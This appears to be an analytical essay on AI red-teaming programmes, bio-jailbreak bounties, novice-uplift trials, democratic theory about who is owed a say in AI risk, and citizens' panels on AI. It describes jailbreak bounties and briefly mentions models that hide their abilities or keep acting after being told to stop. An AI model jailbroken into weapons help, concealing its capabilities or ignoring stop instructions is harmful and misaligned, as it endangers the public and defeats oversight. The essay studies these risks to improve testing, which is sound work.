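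OpenAI vets every applicant to its biological risk bounties. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a jailbreak that worked on five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. Applicants state their name, affiliation and experience. That may screen out some dangerous people, but a talented hobbyist with no affiliation could look worse on the form than a mediocre professional.

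Government testers can contribute classified knowledge. Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic assess nuclear risks, which few outsiders could do because much of the relevant science is classified. Government testers also find flaws that don't require classified knowledge. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A good hacker in an open contest might have found the same flaws, so this case is better evidence for the value of close cooperation with the developer than for the value of security clearances.

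### Would the answer actually help?

A jailbreak shows that someone can get a model to answer a forbidden question, but people often confuse this with showing that the answer would help someone make a weapon. A model with weak safeguards may lack the information needed to be dangerous.

In Anthropic's public challenge, the automated grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards. If that model's answer was detailed but wrong, a participant could have passed by extracting the same mistakes. This is a reasonable way to test a safeguard, which should block the attempt whether or not the answer is correct, but it doesn't measure weapons uplift.

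Judging the content takes specialists. OpenAI's job notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists reviewing bounty submissions that require expertise in biology among the duties. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge their answers. But a specialist's opinion is not enough, because an answer that would help a virologist may be useless to a beginner who can't spot its errors or carry out the steps by hand. The direct way to measure how much a model helps beginners is to give it to some of them and withhold it from others.

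Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so only novices took part. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

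Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for completing the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

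The biology experts and superforecasters who made the forecasts overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. A panel that relied on their judgement would have concluded that AI more than doubled a novice's chances of success.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices some help, but not much.

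Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. People who had never tried the models for this work would therefore have been a poor source on how much the models helped, even after weeks in the same laboratory.

AI has improved a lot since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and expensive, since participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, about six times the effort spent on Anthropic's public challenge. Computer-based studies are easier to repeat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten novices from non-scientific fields answered written questions and 47 with scientific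 or technical backgrounds did programming tasks. But such studies cannot test whether someone can keep cells alive, and Hong and colleagues found that good performance on written tests may overstate a model's usefulness in the laboratory. A sensible compromise would be to run laboratory trials at regular intervals and use computer-based studies to decide when to bring the next one forward.

### Protection for uninvited testers

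Some of the most useful testers may never join a programme. A user who notices something alarming might test whether it happens again, and thereby break the company's terms of service. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

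Lay testers have more to fear than well-known researchers because they are less likely to have a lawyer or a contact at the company. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* says that companies explicitly permit testing only through programmes whose members they select.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, showing that a chatbot encourages delusions is not clearly security research.

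HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and refrain from legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. But adoption is voluntary, so testers have to check whether each company has signed up. A law could give everyone the same protection, provided it defined good faith clearly enough to exclude people who were really trying to get help with a weapon.

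The EU Code goes further for professional evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. This requirement doesn't help ordinary users.

### What testers may tell the public

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. CyberScoop describes a similar policy at Anthropic, which supports researchers' right to disclose flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI's biological bounty is much stricter, with a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything participants write, receive and discover.

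One good reason to keep the methods secret is that a jailbreak can work on several companies' models, and fixing one model doesn't protect the others. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all against one openly available model, and none of them worked on any closed model. They gave the full set of attacks to the UK and US government institutes.

A company could keep attack methods secret and still publish, after each bounty, how many people took part, how long they spent, how many forbidden questions they got the model to answer, and how quickly it fixed the flaws. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether a safeguard withstood 1,000 hours of attack or was hardly tested. Anthropic published most of these figures after its public challenge.

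### Who decides what to look for?

Even when anyone can join a red-teaming exercise, the organisers may still decide which harms to test for. At DEF CON, participation was open, but the organisers had already chosen which harms would earn points. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's own staff generally decide first what to test, because they know most about the new model, and that outside testers then refine or broaden the list. This is efficient, but a company might also leave out a risk it would rather not know about.

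The company also decides what counts as success. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. The results of the public challenge support him. One person succeeded by Anthropic's definition, but four got detailed answers to all eight questions. An attacker who needed those answers would not care whether getting them required one method or several.

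Anthropic could argue that a universal jailbreak is worse because anyone who learns it can reuse it on new questions. That justifies a larger prize for universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify ignoring the others. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2025 bounty by offering $10,000 to the first team that answered every question with several jailbreaks. In its terms for GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped that prize and made awards for partial success discretionary.

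Testers who are free to explore can find harms that nobody listed. Outside testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built new safeguards and tests in response. These testers were a selected group, so a small panel that is free to explore may find more kinds of harm than a huge crowd with a fixed list. Crowds can also be given this freedom. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a follow-up contest in which participants looked for flaws missing from a model's published description.

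Companies could reserve part of each prize fund for serious harms outside their list and let independent judges award it. Gray Swan's first agent contest already had outside judges from the UK and US government institutes, but they judged behaviours the organisers had chosen.

### Matching the format to the risk

Who should test depends mostly on how easy a successful attack is to recognise and how dangerous its output would be outside the test. Anyone should be able to take part when success is easy to check and the output is harmless. If the real output would be dangerous, the public can attack the safeguard with harmless substitute questions, and vetted specialists can then try the successful methods on the dangerous questions. Specialists need to do this because a safeguard may be weaker on the substitutes than on the dangerous ones. If only specialists could recognise a successful attack,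 they should do the testing from the start.

| Risk | Who should test |
|---|---|
| Bias, false claims, failures in a particular language | Anyone, especially people from the groups affected |
| Hijacked agents | Anyone, in a simulated environment where software checks what the agent did |
| Jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons | Anyone, with harmless substitutes, followed by vetted specialists |
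| Accuracy of advice on weapons | Specialists, with security clearance for nuclear weapons |
| How much a model helps novices | Novices, as subjects in a supervised trial |
| Loss of control | Specialists with access to the model's records, and the public in simulations |

Loss of control is the hardest risk to assign to either method. Even a large crowd is unlikely to catch a model that hides its abilities, but it could help find the circumstances in which agents misbehave. Organizers of an open contest might ask people to recreate ordinary situations from their own jobs, such as a payroll deadline or a hospital shift change, and reward entries in which an agent kept going after being told to stop. Software could record whether the agent stopped, and if it didn't, specialists could investigate why.

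## Who is owed a say when a catastrophe would affect everyone, including future generations?

Organisers can pick testers for their skill at finding flaws, but a dangerous model could also kill people who lack that skill. Whether those people are owed a say is a question of democratic theory and has little to do with how many flaws they would find.

### From affected interests to a world electorate

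The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". *The Right to AI* (2025) bases part of its case for public participation in AI on the same idea.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle goes much further than most of its supporters would like. A 2021 summary of Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* gives the main steps:

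1. A democracy needs an electorate before it can vote on anything, so a vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate.
2. People share a country partly because their interests are linked, but links of interest also cross borders. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, yet it affects everyone who fishes the same waters.
3. Giving a vote only to those whom the decision actually affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on what the voters decide.
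4. The vote should therefore go to everyone whom any of the options might affect.
5. Someone also has to choose the options, and almost anything could go on the agenda, so almost everyone has something at stake.

Goodin concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible in practice and suggests using international law to compensate people harmed by decisions they had no vote in.

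*Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) adds that including people with no stake does no harm, since they would vote at random and not affect the outcome. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If 100 affected people split 60 to 40 and 10,000 others vote at random, the affected majority wins only about 58% of the time.

The third step is also open to challenge. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius (2018) says that a decision affects a person if its possible outcomes differ in value for that person. Working this out requires knowing the options but not which one will win. Arrhenius would therefore include only people with a stake in the choice, and would reduce a person's influence if the effect on them is unlikely. Most of the world would then have little or no say in most decisions.

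The boundary problem is the difficulty of deciding who belongs to the electorate. The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that it has no democratic solution, because a vote on who is affected would need an electorate, which would have to be chosen by another vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that no such vote is necessary, because a theory of people's interests and the facts about consequences determine who is affected. He treats the principle that those affected should have a say as an ideal for judging institutions, not as a procedure to follow before every decision.

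The dispute between Goodin and Arrhenius hardly matters for human extinction. If releasing a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody, every living person would have something at stake, so both would give them all a say. They would disagree about a company's ordinary decisions, such as what to charge for a chatbot.

### The people whom the law binds

According to the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey a law should have a say in it, and no one else should. Supporters like the principle partly because it seems to match existing electorates, but it may include many more people. Arrhenius points out that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted, so in one sense South African law already binds everyone in the world.

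The principle gives an odd result for AI if it applies to one law at a time. A law on frontier models might directly bind about a dozen companies, so those companies would have a say in it while the people a model might kill would have none. Most supporters would avoid this by applying the principle to a state's laws as a whole, which gives every resident a vote on all of them. Foreigners would still have no say in a risk they share equally. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both principles unsatisfactory and argues that theorists need to settle together who decides, on what issues and for which people.

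### A say in proportion to the stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election, but when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let a mildly interested majority impose a great loss on a minority. They also prove that if people vote in their own interests and each vote carries the right weight, the majority will choose the best outcome for society, judged with extra concern for those who are worse off.

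Suppose a model would give each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but would also give a million patients with a fatal disease a 10% chance of survival. Each patient has about 1,000 times as much at stake as anyone else, but the expected gain for all the patients is 100,000 lives, while the expected loss for everyone else is 800,000. If votes were proportional to the expected lives at stake, the patients would have about 11% of the total and would be outvoted.

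This result depends on the estimate of the risk. If the chance of dying were one in a million, everyone else's expected loss would be only 8,000 lives, and the patients would hold about 93% of the votes. Whoever supplied the probability would in effect decide the election. AI experts and superforecasters differ about eightfold on the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, so nobody could set these weights without taking a side in that disagreement.

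*The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) discusses an alternative proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they liked. Someone who feared extinction could use most of theirs on AI. But people might neglect an unfamiliar danger, as Americans did when they ranked messages about existential risk below messages about jobs.

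### Beginning with the most affected

*Participatory AI* advises organisers to start with the people a system is most likely to harm. It warns that a panel drawn from the general public may dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have less at stake. This is sensible for an algorithm that decides who receives a disability benefit, but it's not obvious who would come first if everyone could die.

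But most catastrophes would leave survivors, and exposure to them would be very unequal. In the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, death rates varied more than 30-fold between countries, and differences in average income explained much of the variation. The effects of an AI-assisted epidemic might be similarly unequal. Nurses and care workers would meet infected people first, and a country that makes no vaccines might wait months for them. After a cyberattack on a power grid, someone who depends on a ventilator at home could die within hours, while a neighbour might lose only some frozen food.

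The ability to recover also matters. A household with savings can survive several months without work, but a day labourer's family may go hungry after a week. Two people who face the same chance of an event could therefore have very different amounts to lose.

None of this identifies a most affected group if the outcome is certain death for everybody. A child might still lose 80 years of life and an elderly person five, but few democrats would give the child 16 times as many votes, even if a proxy could cast them. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, it seems more reasonable to treat the stakes as roughly equal and give everyone the same chance of a seat on a panel.

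Organisers could therefore use different panels for different questions. A random sample suits the question of whether any chance of extinction is acceptable. A panel on preparing for epidemics should reserve many of its seats for people like care workers and day labourers, who have more to lose and would know more about what could go wrong.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Future people cannot vote or correct their representatives, and they may greatly outnumber the living. If 8 billion living people and 80 billion future people had equal weight, the living would have about 9% of the say. Representatives of future people, voting as a bloc, could then defeat a policy that every living person supported.

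Nobody knows how many future people there will be. The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament give very different results:

| Number of future people | Share of the say for 8 billion living people |
|---|---|
| 9 billion (college graduates' forecast) | 47% |
| 80 billion (the example above) | 9% |
| 135 billion (experts' forecast) | 5.6% |
| 500 billion (superforecasters' forecast) | 1.6% |

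Discounting the future would change the shares again. If each of the 80 billion future people counted for a tenth as much as a living person, the living would have half the say. But any such fraction is arbitrary.

The number of future people also depends on the decision. If a company released a model that killed everyone, there would be no future people, so none would have been left out of the vote. A rule that counts only people who will exist is therefore easiest to satisfy when the choice is most destructive. Counting everyone who might exist avoids this problem, but it also gives a say to people who never will.

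Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that major political decisions mostly do not affect, in the ordinary sense, people who will live several generations from now. Such decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Tännsjö quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that three centuries after a choice between two policies, a community might contain no one who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. Anyone alive then would owe their existence to the chosen policy, so if their life was worth living, they could not complain that the policy had made them worse off.

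This argument implies that if people permanently lost control of AI and their distant descendants lived dull but bearable lives, those descendants could not say the mistake had harmed them, because they would not have existed without it. It also implies that extinction would not harm future generations, because they would never exist.

Tännsjö thinks an action can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, so he doesn't conclude that either outcome would be acceptable. He concludes that the living should make decisions about the distant future by looking for the morally right answer rather than by adding up interests.

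By the Condorcet jury theorem, which Tännsjö cites, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than not. If 10,001 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if they are each right 49% of the time. A large electorate would therefore be a bad way to settle a technical question that most people get wrong. It might do better on a moral question, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against.

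Tännsjö's argument does not apply to children who are already alive, and nearly a third of the world's population is under 18. These children could suffer most of the consequences of decisions made this decade, but almost none of them can vote. Goodin thinks parents represent young children's interests reasonably well, and has a hunch that grandparents would do so more impartially. Grandparents may be less impartial about AI, because older people have the most to gain from rapid medical progress and fewer years of life to lose.

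### Who could speak for future people?

Parents and grandparents are less useful as representatives of people who will live 300 years from now. Goodin observes that concern spreads thinner with each generation. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin's figure of 256 corresponds to eight generations). Each of those descendants will have about as many ancestors alive today, so no one ancestor has much reason to feel specially responsible.

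Goodin therefore prefers an official with a legal duty to protect future generations. Wales has had one since 2016. Under a 2015 law, its Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. A body must publish its response, but can reject a recommendation if it gives a good reason.

The best-known test of the commissioner's influence was a plan for a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. He cited cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition influenced him. The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner, whose powers cover Welsh public bodies but not AI companies.

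Such an office can easily disappear, as Israel's did. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and the commission could slow down bills because it was entitled to time to prepare an opinion. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. Goodin would call this undemocratic even though an elected majority did it, because he thinks democratic principles require some protection for future interests.

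Another approach is to ask ordinary people to imagine that they belong to a later generation. In a Japanese experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues had groups of three divide money, and a group that took more for itself left less for later groups. When one member spoke for later generations, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% when no one did.

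Saijo and others have since tried the method, which they call Future Design, on real policies. In 2015, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan asked some residents to plan as present-day citizens and others to plan as though they lived there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a joint plan, and more than half of its measures came from the 2060 group.

These exercises are good evidence that a change of role can make people more patient, but they don't show that the participants knew what later generations would want. In the laboratory, later groups obviously wanted more money. In a debate about AI, one person speaking for 2060 might demand a ban on a dangerous model, while another might oppose the ban because the model could discover cures. Nobody from 2060 could correct either of them, which is why Tännsjö doubts that such people are representatives at all.

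Proxies would be more useful if they defended an interest that hardly depends on guesses about future tastes. Goodin argues that one generation of voters has no right to take away the next generation's power to make its own laws. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's view that respect for free choice does not extend to selling oneself into slavery. A permanent handover of government to AI would violate this limit whether there were 9 billion future people or 500 billion, and whoever they were. A proxy could ask whether later generations could reverse each proposal. Many lesser decisions are irreversible too, so irreversibility should lead to special scrutiny rather than an automatic ban.

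### A say is not a right to refuse

Each patient secretly injected with plutonium in the American radiation experiments had a right to refuse, so a national vote in favour would not have made the injections acceptable. Someone whom an AI company exposes to a risk of death might feel they have the same right, even if most people accept the risk.

Arrhenius allows influence to take different forms, including a vote, a veto and a right only to speak. He discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but she does not owe them a vote on it. They may try to persuade her with flowers and poems, and she may refuse them all.

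A woman can refuse her suitors because her refusal leaves them free to marry someone else, but nobody can refuse a global risk without refusing it for everyone else too. If every living person had a veto over a model's release and only one in a million used it, there would still be 8,000 vetoes. The same rule would probably stop all air travel. A veto also imposes a delay on people who did not consent to it, such as a patient who might have survived with the model's help.

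The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to have others expose them to danger, but that this right can give way if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving plausibly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. Frontier AI is harder to justify this way, because a farmer without internet access would face the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders but get a much smaller share of the benefits.

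By this standard, a company would have to justify the risk by showing what the farmer gains. Benefits to the world as a whole would not be enough. The farmer would have no veto, but would be entitled to a justification and should have some way to dispute it.

Compensation can sometimes take the place of consent, as in Goodin's proposal for international law. But compensating people would be difficult even after a catastrophe with many survivors. At $1 million for each death, a company that caused a million deaths would owe $1 trillion, which very few companies could pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim the money, so any protection against that risk has to come before the decision.

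### Doesn't an elected government already provide a say?

A critic could accept the all-affected principle and still see no need for citizens' panels. Voters elect a government that can regulate AI companies, and they can vote it out if it regulates them badly. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recognises that people may have their say through representatives. Lawmakers in California and the EU have already passed rules for frontier models.

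The critic is right that a panel cannot claim the same authority. If organisers drew 1,000 people from the whole world by lot, each person would have a 1 in 8 million chance of a seat, and nobody outside the panel could vote its members out. A panel can inform and advise an elected government, but that does not entitle it to overrule the government.

But elections give no say to most of the people at risk. Only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius imagines American voters choosing whether to hold a nuclear test in Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, or near the Mexican border, where it would kill Mexicans. With only Americans voting, they would predictably choose the border.

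*Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024) argues that national electorates made more sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. Governments can now do great harm at a distance, so where someone lives is a poor guide to whose decisions affect them. Fung and Gray recall that a Latin American friend of the political scientist Robert Dahl half-seriously asked for a vote in US elections. The request seems more reasonable if the next US government might decide whether to allow a model that could kill the friend's grandchildren.

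Other governments can still speak for their own citizens. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant. Danes had no vote on the plant, but they protested and their politicians lobbied Sweden for years. Sweden closed the two reactors in 1999 and 2005, partly because of Danish pressure. A poor country with little to offer in return would find it harder to influence an AI superpower. Proposals for a global citizens' assembly are meant to give people in such countries a more direct voice.

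Even within its own country, a government may not have made the decision that matters. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, argues that no democratic body has authority over the principles that govern how AI systems behave. Anthropic has published a document setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have, but Abiri argues that publishing such principles does not mean the public has authorised them.

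A defender of elected government could answer that legislators who leave companies alone have also made a decision, and voters can punish them for it. This answer is fair if voters know what their representatives are allowing. It is less convincing when companies keep assessments of their unreleased models confidential, because voters can hardly punish a government for tolerating a danger they have never heard of.

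Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that requires no new electorate. A decision that threatens important interests of people who have no influence over it would trigger an investigation into whether democracy has failed them. Before approving a dangerous model, a regulator could apply this by publishing a list of the groups whose members could die but cannot vote, with who spoke for each group and what they said.

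## What have citizens' panels and deliberative polls concluded about frontier AI risks?

Citizens' panels on AI have mostly asked for more oversight, openness and human control. They have concluded very little about catastrophe, because hardly any organiser has asked them about it. The best-documented exercises up to late 2026 dealt with how chatbots should behave, decision-making software, jobs and education.

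### Oversight ahead of any single risk

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a survey on AI safety with OpenAI, which agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. CIP recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks they completed a sentence about making AI safe for the public that began "I want to make sure". They could write their own ending or pick the better of two that other people had written. The survey was not a deliberative poll, because participants had no briefing papers or group discussion.

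CIP supplied 92 of the 136 endings and participants supplied 44. Each ending's score was based on how often it won its contests, so a score of 67 means it won roughly two out of three. Participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-scoring ending, at 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation scored 66. The lowest-scoring ending, at 20, was to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

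When CIP sorted the statements into 15 groups, oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse, which includes scams, disinformation and weapons, came fourth and was the highest-ranked type of risk. "Advanced AI", which covers systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth, ahead of social and economic harms such as lost jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues later found that jobs ranked ahead of existential risk, but they measured what would move people to act, whereas CIP asked what would make AI safe.

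The statement that AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third-lowest. It combines a claim about danger with a drastic remedy, so we can't tell from the score which part people disliked. A low score also means only that people usually preferred the alternative. A worry about users becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37. Within two years, chatbots' effects on vulnerable users were among the most publicised harms of AI.

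CIP had decided beforehand to remove statements that it could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Someone who believed this could vote for strict regulation but not for stopping AI development altogether. The rule made sense for CIP's purpose, which was to find risks that OpenAI could test for. But it also means the survey cannot show how many Americans would have preferred to stop, which anyone consulting the public about extinction would need to know.

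The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit on frontier AI. Connected by Data organised the panel, and the Mozilla Foundation was among its supporters (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, 2023). The Sortition Foundation, which selects citizens' panels by lot, chose the members, and 11 people from across England took part. They questioned experts, went to fringe events and followed the news from the summit.

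Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists their seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens as well as experts and governments.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the centre of decisions.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities.
4. Training and support for workers, perhaps with money from employers.
5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on.
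6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved.

For the last of these, the panel suggested an AI version of an aircraft's black box. It would protect a company's intellectual property in normal times, but investigators could share its contents openly after something went wrong. That would be useful after a catastrophe or near miss, although the panel mentioned neither in its recommendations.

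The 11 members, ordinary citizens who had followed a summit on frontier AI, also listed what they had wanted to hear more about that week. The list included "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction", along with climate change and the current harms of social media. Eleven people are a very small sample.

### Questions about products

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run much larger exercises with a stricter method, but on subjects further from frontier risk. In October 2023, the lab and Meta brought 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States together online for a weekend to consider what principles should guide how AI chatbots engage with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot,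 whether it should use emotional cues, and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with it.

An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against the proposals. Participants discussed them in small groups on a video platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to speak. Each group then agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without deliberating, so researchers could tell whether opinions would have changed anyway.

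Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. Agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 percentage points in both countries. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between surveys, so some of the new optimism may have come from trying one.

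A second forum, in November 2025, applied the same method to AI agents. It involved 503 people in the United States and India, and the lab's partners were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring agents to get approval before completing an action.

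Requiring approval is also a defence against loss of control, because an agent that always waits for permission can do much less damage. But participants supported the rule as a way to prevent medical and financial errors, and might not have thought it sufficient against a system that was trying to deceive them.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a poll in October 2025 on Colorado's consumer AI law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a sample of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI. The law covers predictive algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI, so the poll does not show whether participants would accept a model that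 could help someone make a weapon.

### A panel that chose its own issues

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, let participants in its citizens' assembly decide what to discuss. In November 2025, it and the University of Geneva convened 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland over four days. According to the Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and available to attend. They drew the 40 by lot from these volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the region's population.

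After hearing from experts and two members of the Swiss parliament, participants identified eight clusters of issues and narrowed them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals include a new federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime.

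None of the five issues was catastrophe or loss of control. The participants came closest in the preamble, which uses the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They oppose letting AI make decisions in their place and want limits on its ability to decide autonomously. The cybercrime task force is also somewhat relevant to the misuse of frontier AI.

These 40 participants were free to choose catastrophe as a subject, so the result is some evidence against the idea that citizens would discuss it if organisers let them. But the format made other subjects easier. Participants had to write proposals for Swiss society and policymakers, and it is much clearer what Switzerland could do to retrain workers than what it could do about a dangerous model that a company is training in California.

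The information participants received may also have mattered. The opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The politicians discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. Participants who had never thought about loss of control would have had little reason to consider it after hearing about these topics.

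### Has anyone asked directly?

Several citizen deliberations from 2025 and 2026 involved AI but focused on subjects other than frontier risks. In a South Korean citizens' assembly on climate policy, 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district deliberated while AI sorted and summarised other people's submissions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) reports that South Korea's Committee for Basic Society launched a separate deliberation by 200 citizens in September on the question in the article's title.

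In the spring of 2026, 99 people attended the one-day Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a stakeholder assembly, so the participants were not a random sample of the public. The event's report covers skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, and recommends a citizens' assembly on AI rather than reporting the conclusions of one.

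The Global Dialogues run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) are more international. *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds held in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. One round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of only about 14 per country. That is enough for a rough global picture but not for conclusions about a particular country. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP also announced a round on how much leeway AI agents should have when they act for users.

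The published highlights of the 2025 rounds concern trust, companionship, children and jobs. Some are relevant to the gradual loss of human influence. For example, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. Respondents trusted AI companies much less than the chatbots (about 34% compared with 55%), so someone who prefers a chatbot's judgement to a politician's may still not want its developer to govern.

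| Exercise | Date | People | Subject | Room for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP survey with OpenAI | June 2023 | 1,000 | Making AI safe for the public | Ten statements on advanced AI, but none on stopping AI |
| Meta forum | October 2023 | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat users | Almost none |
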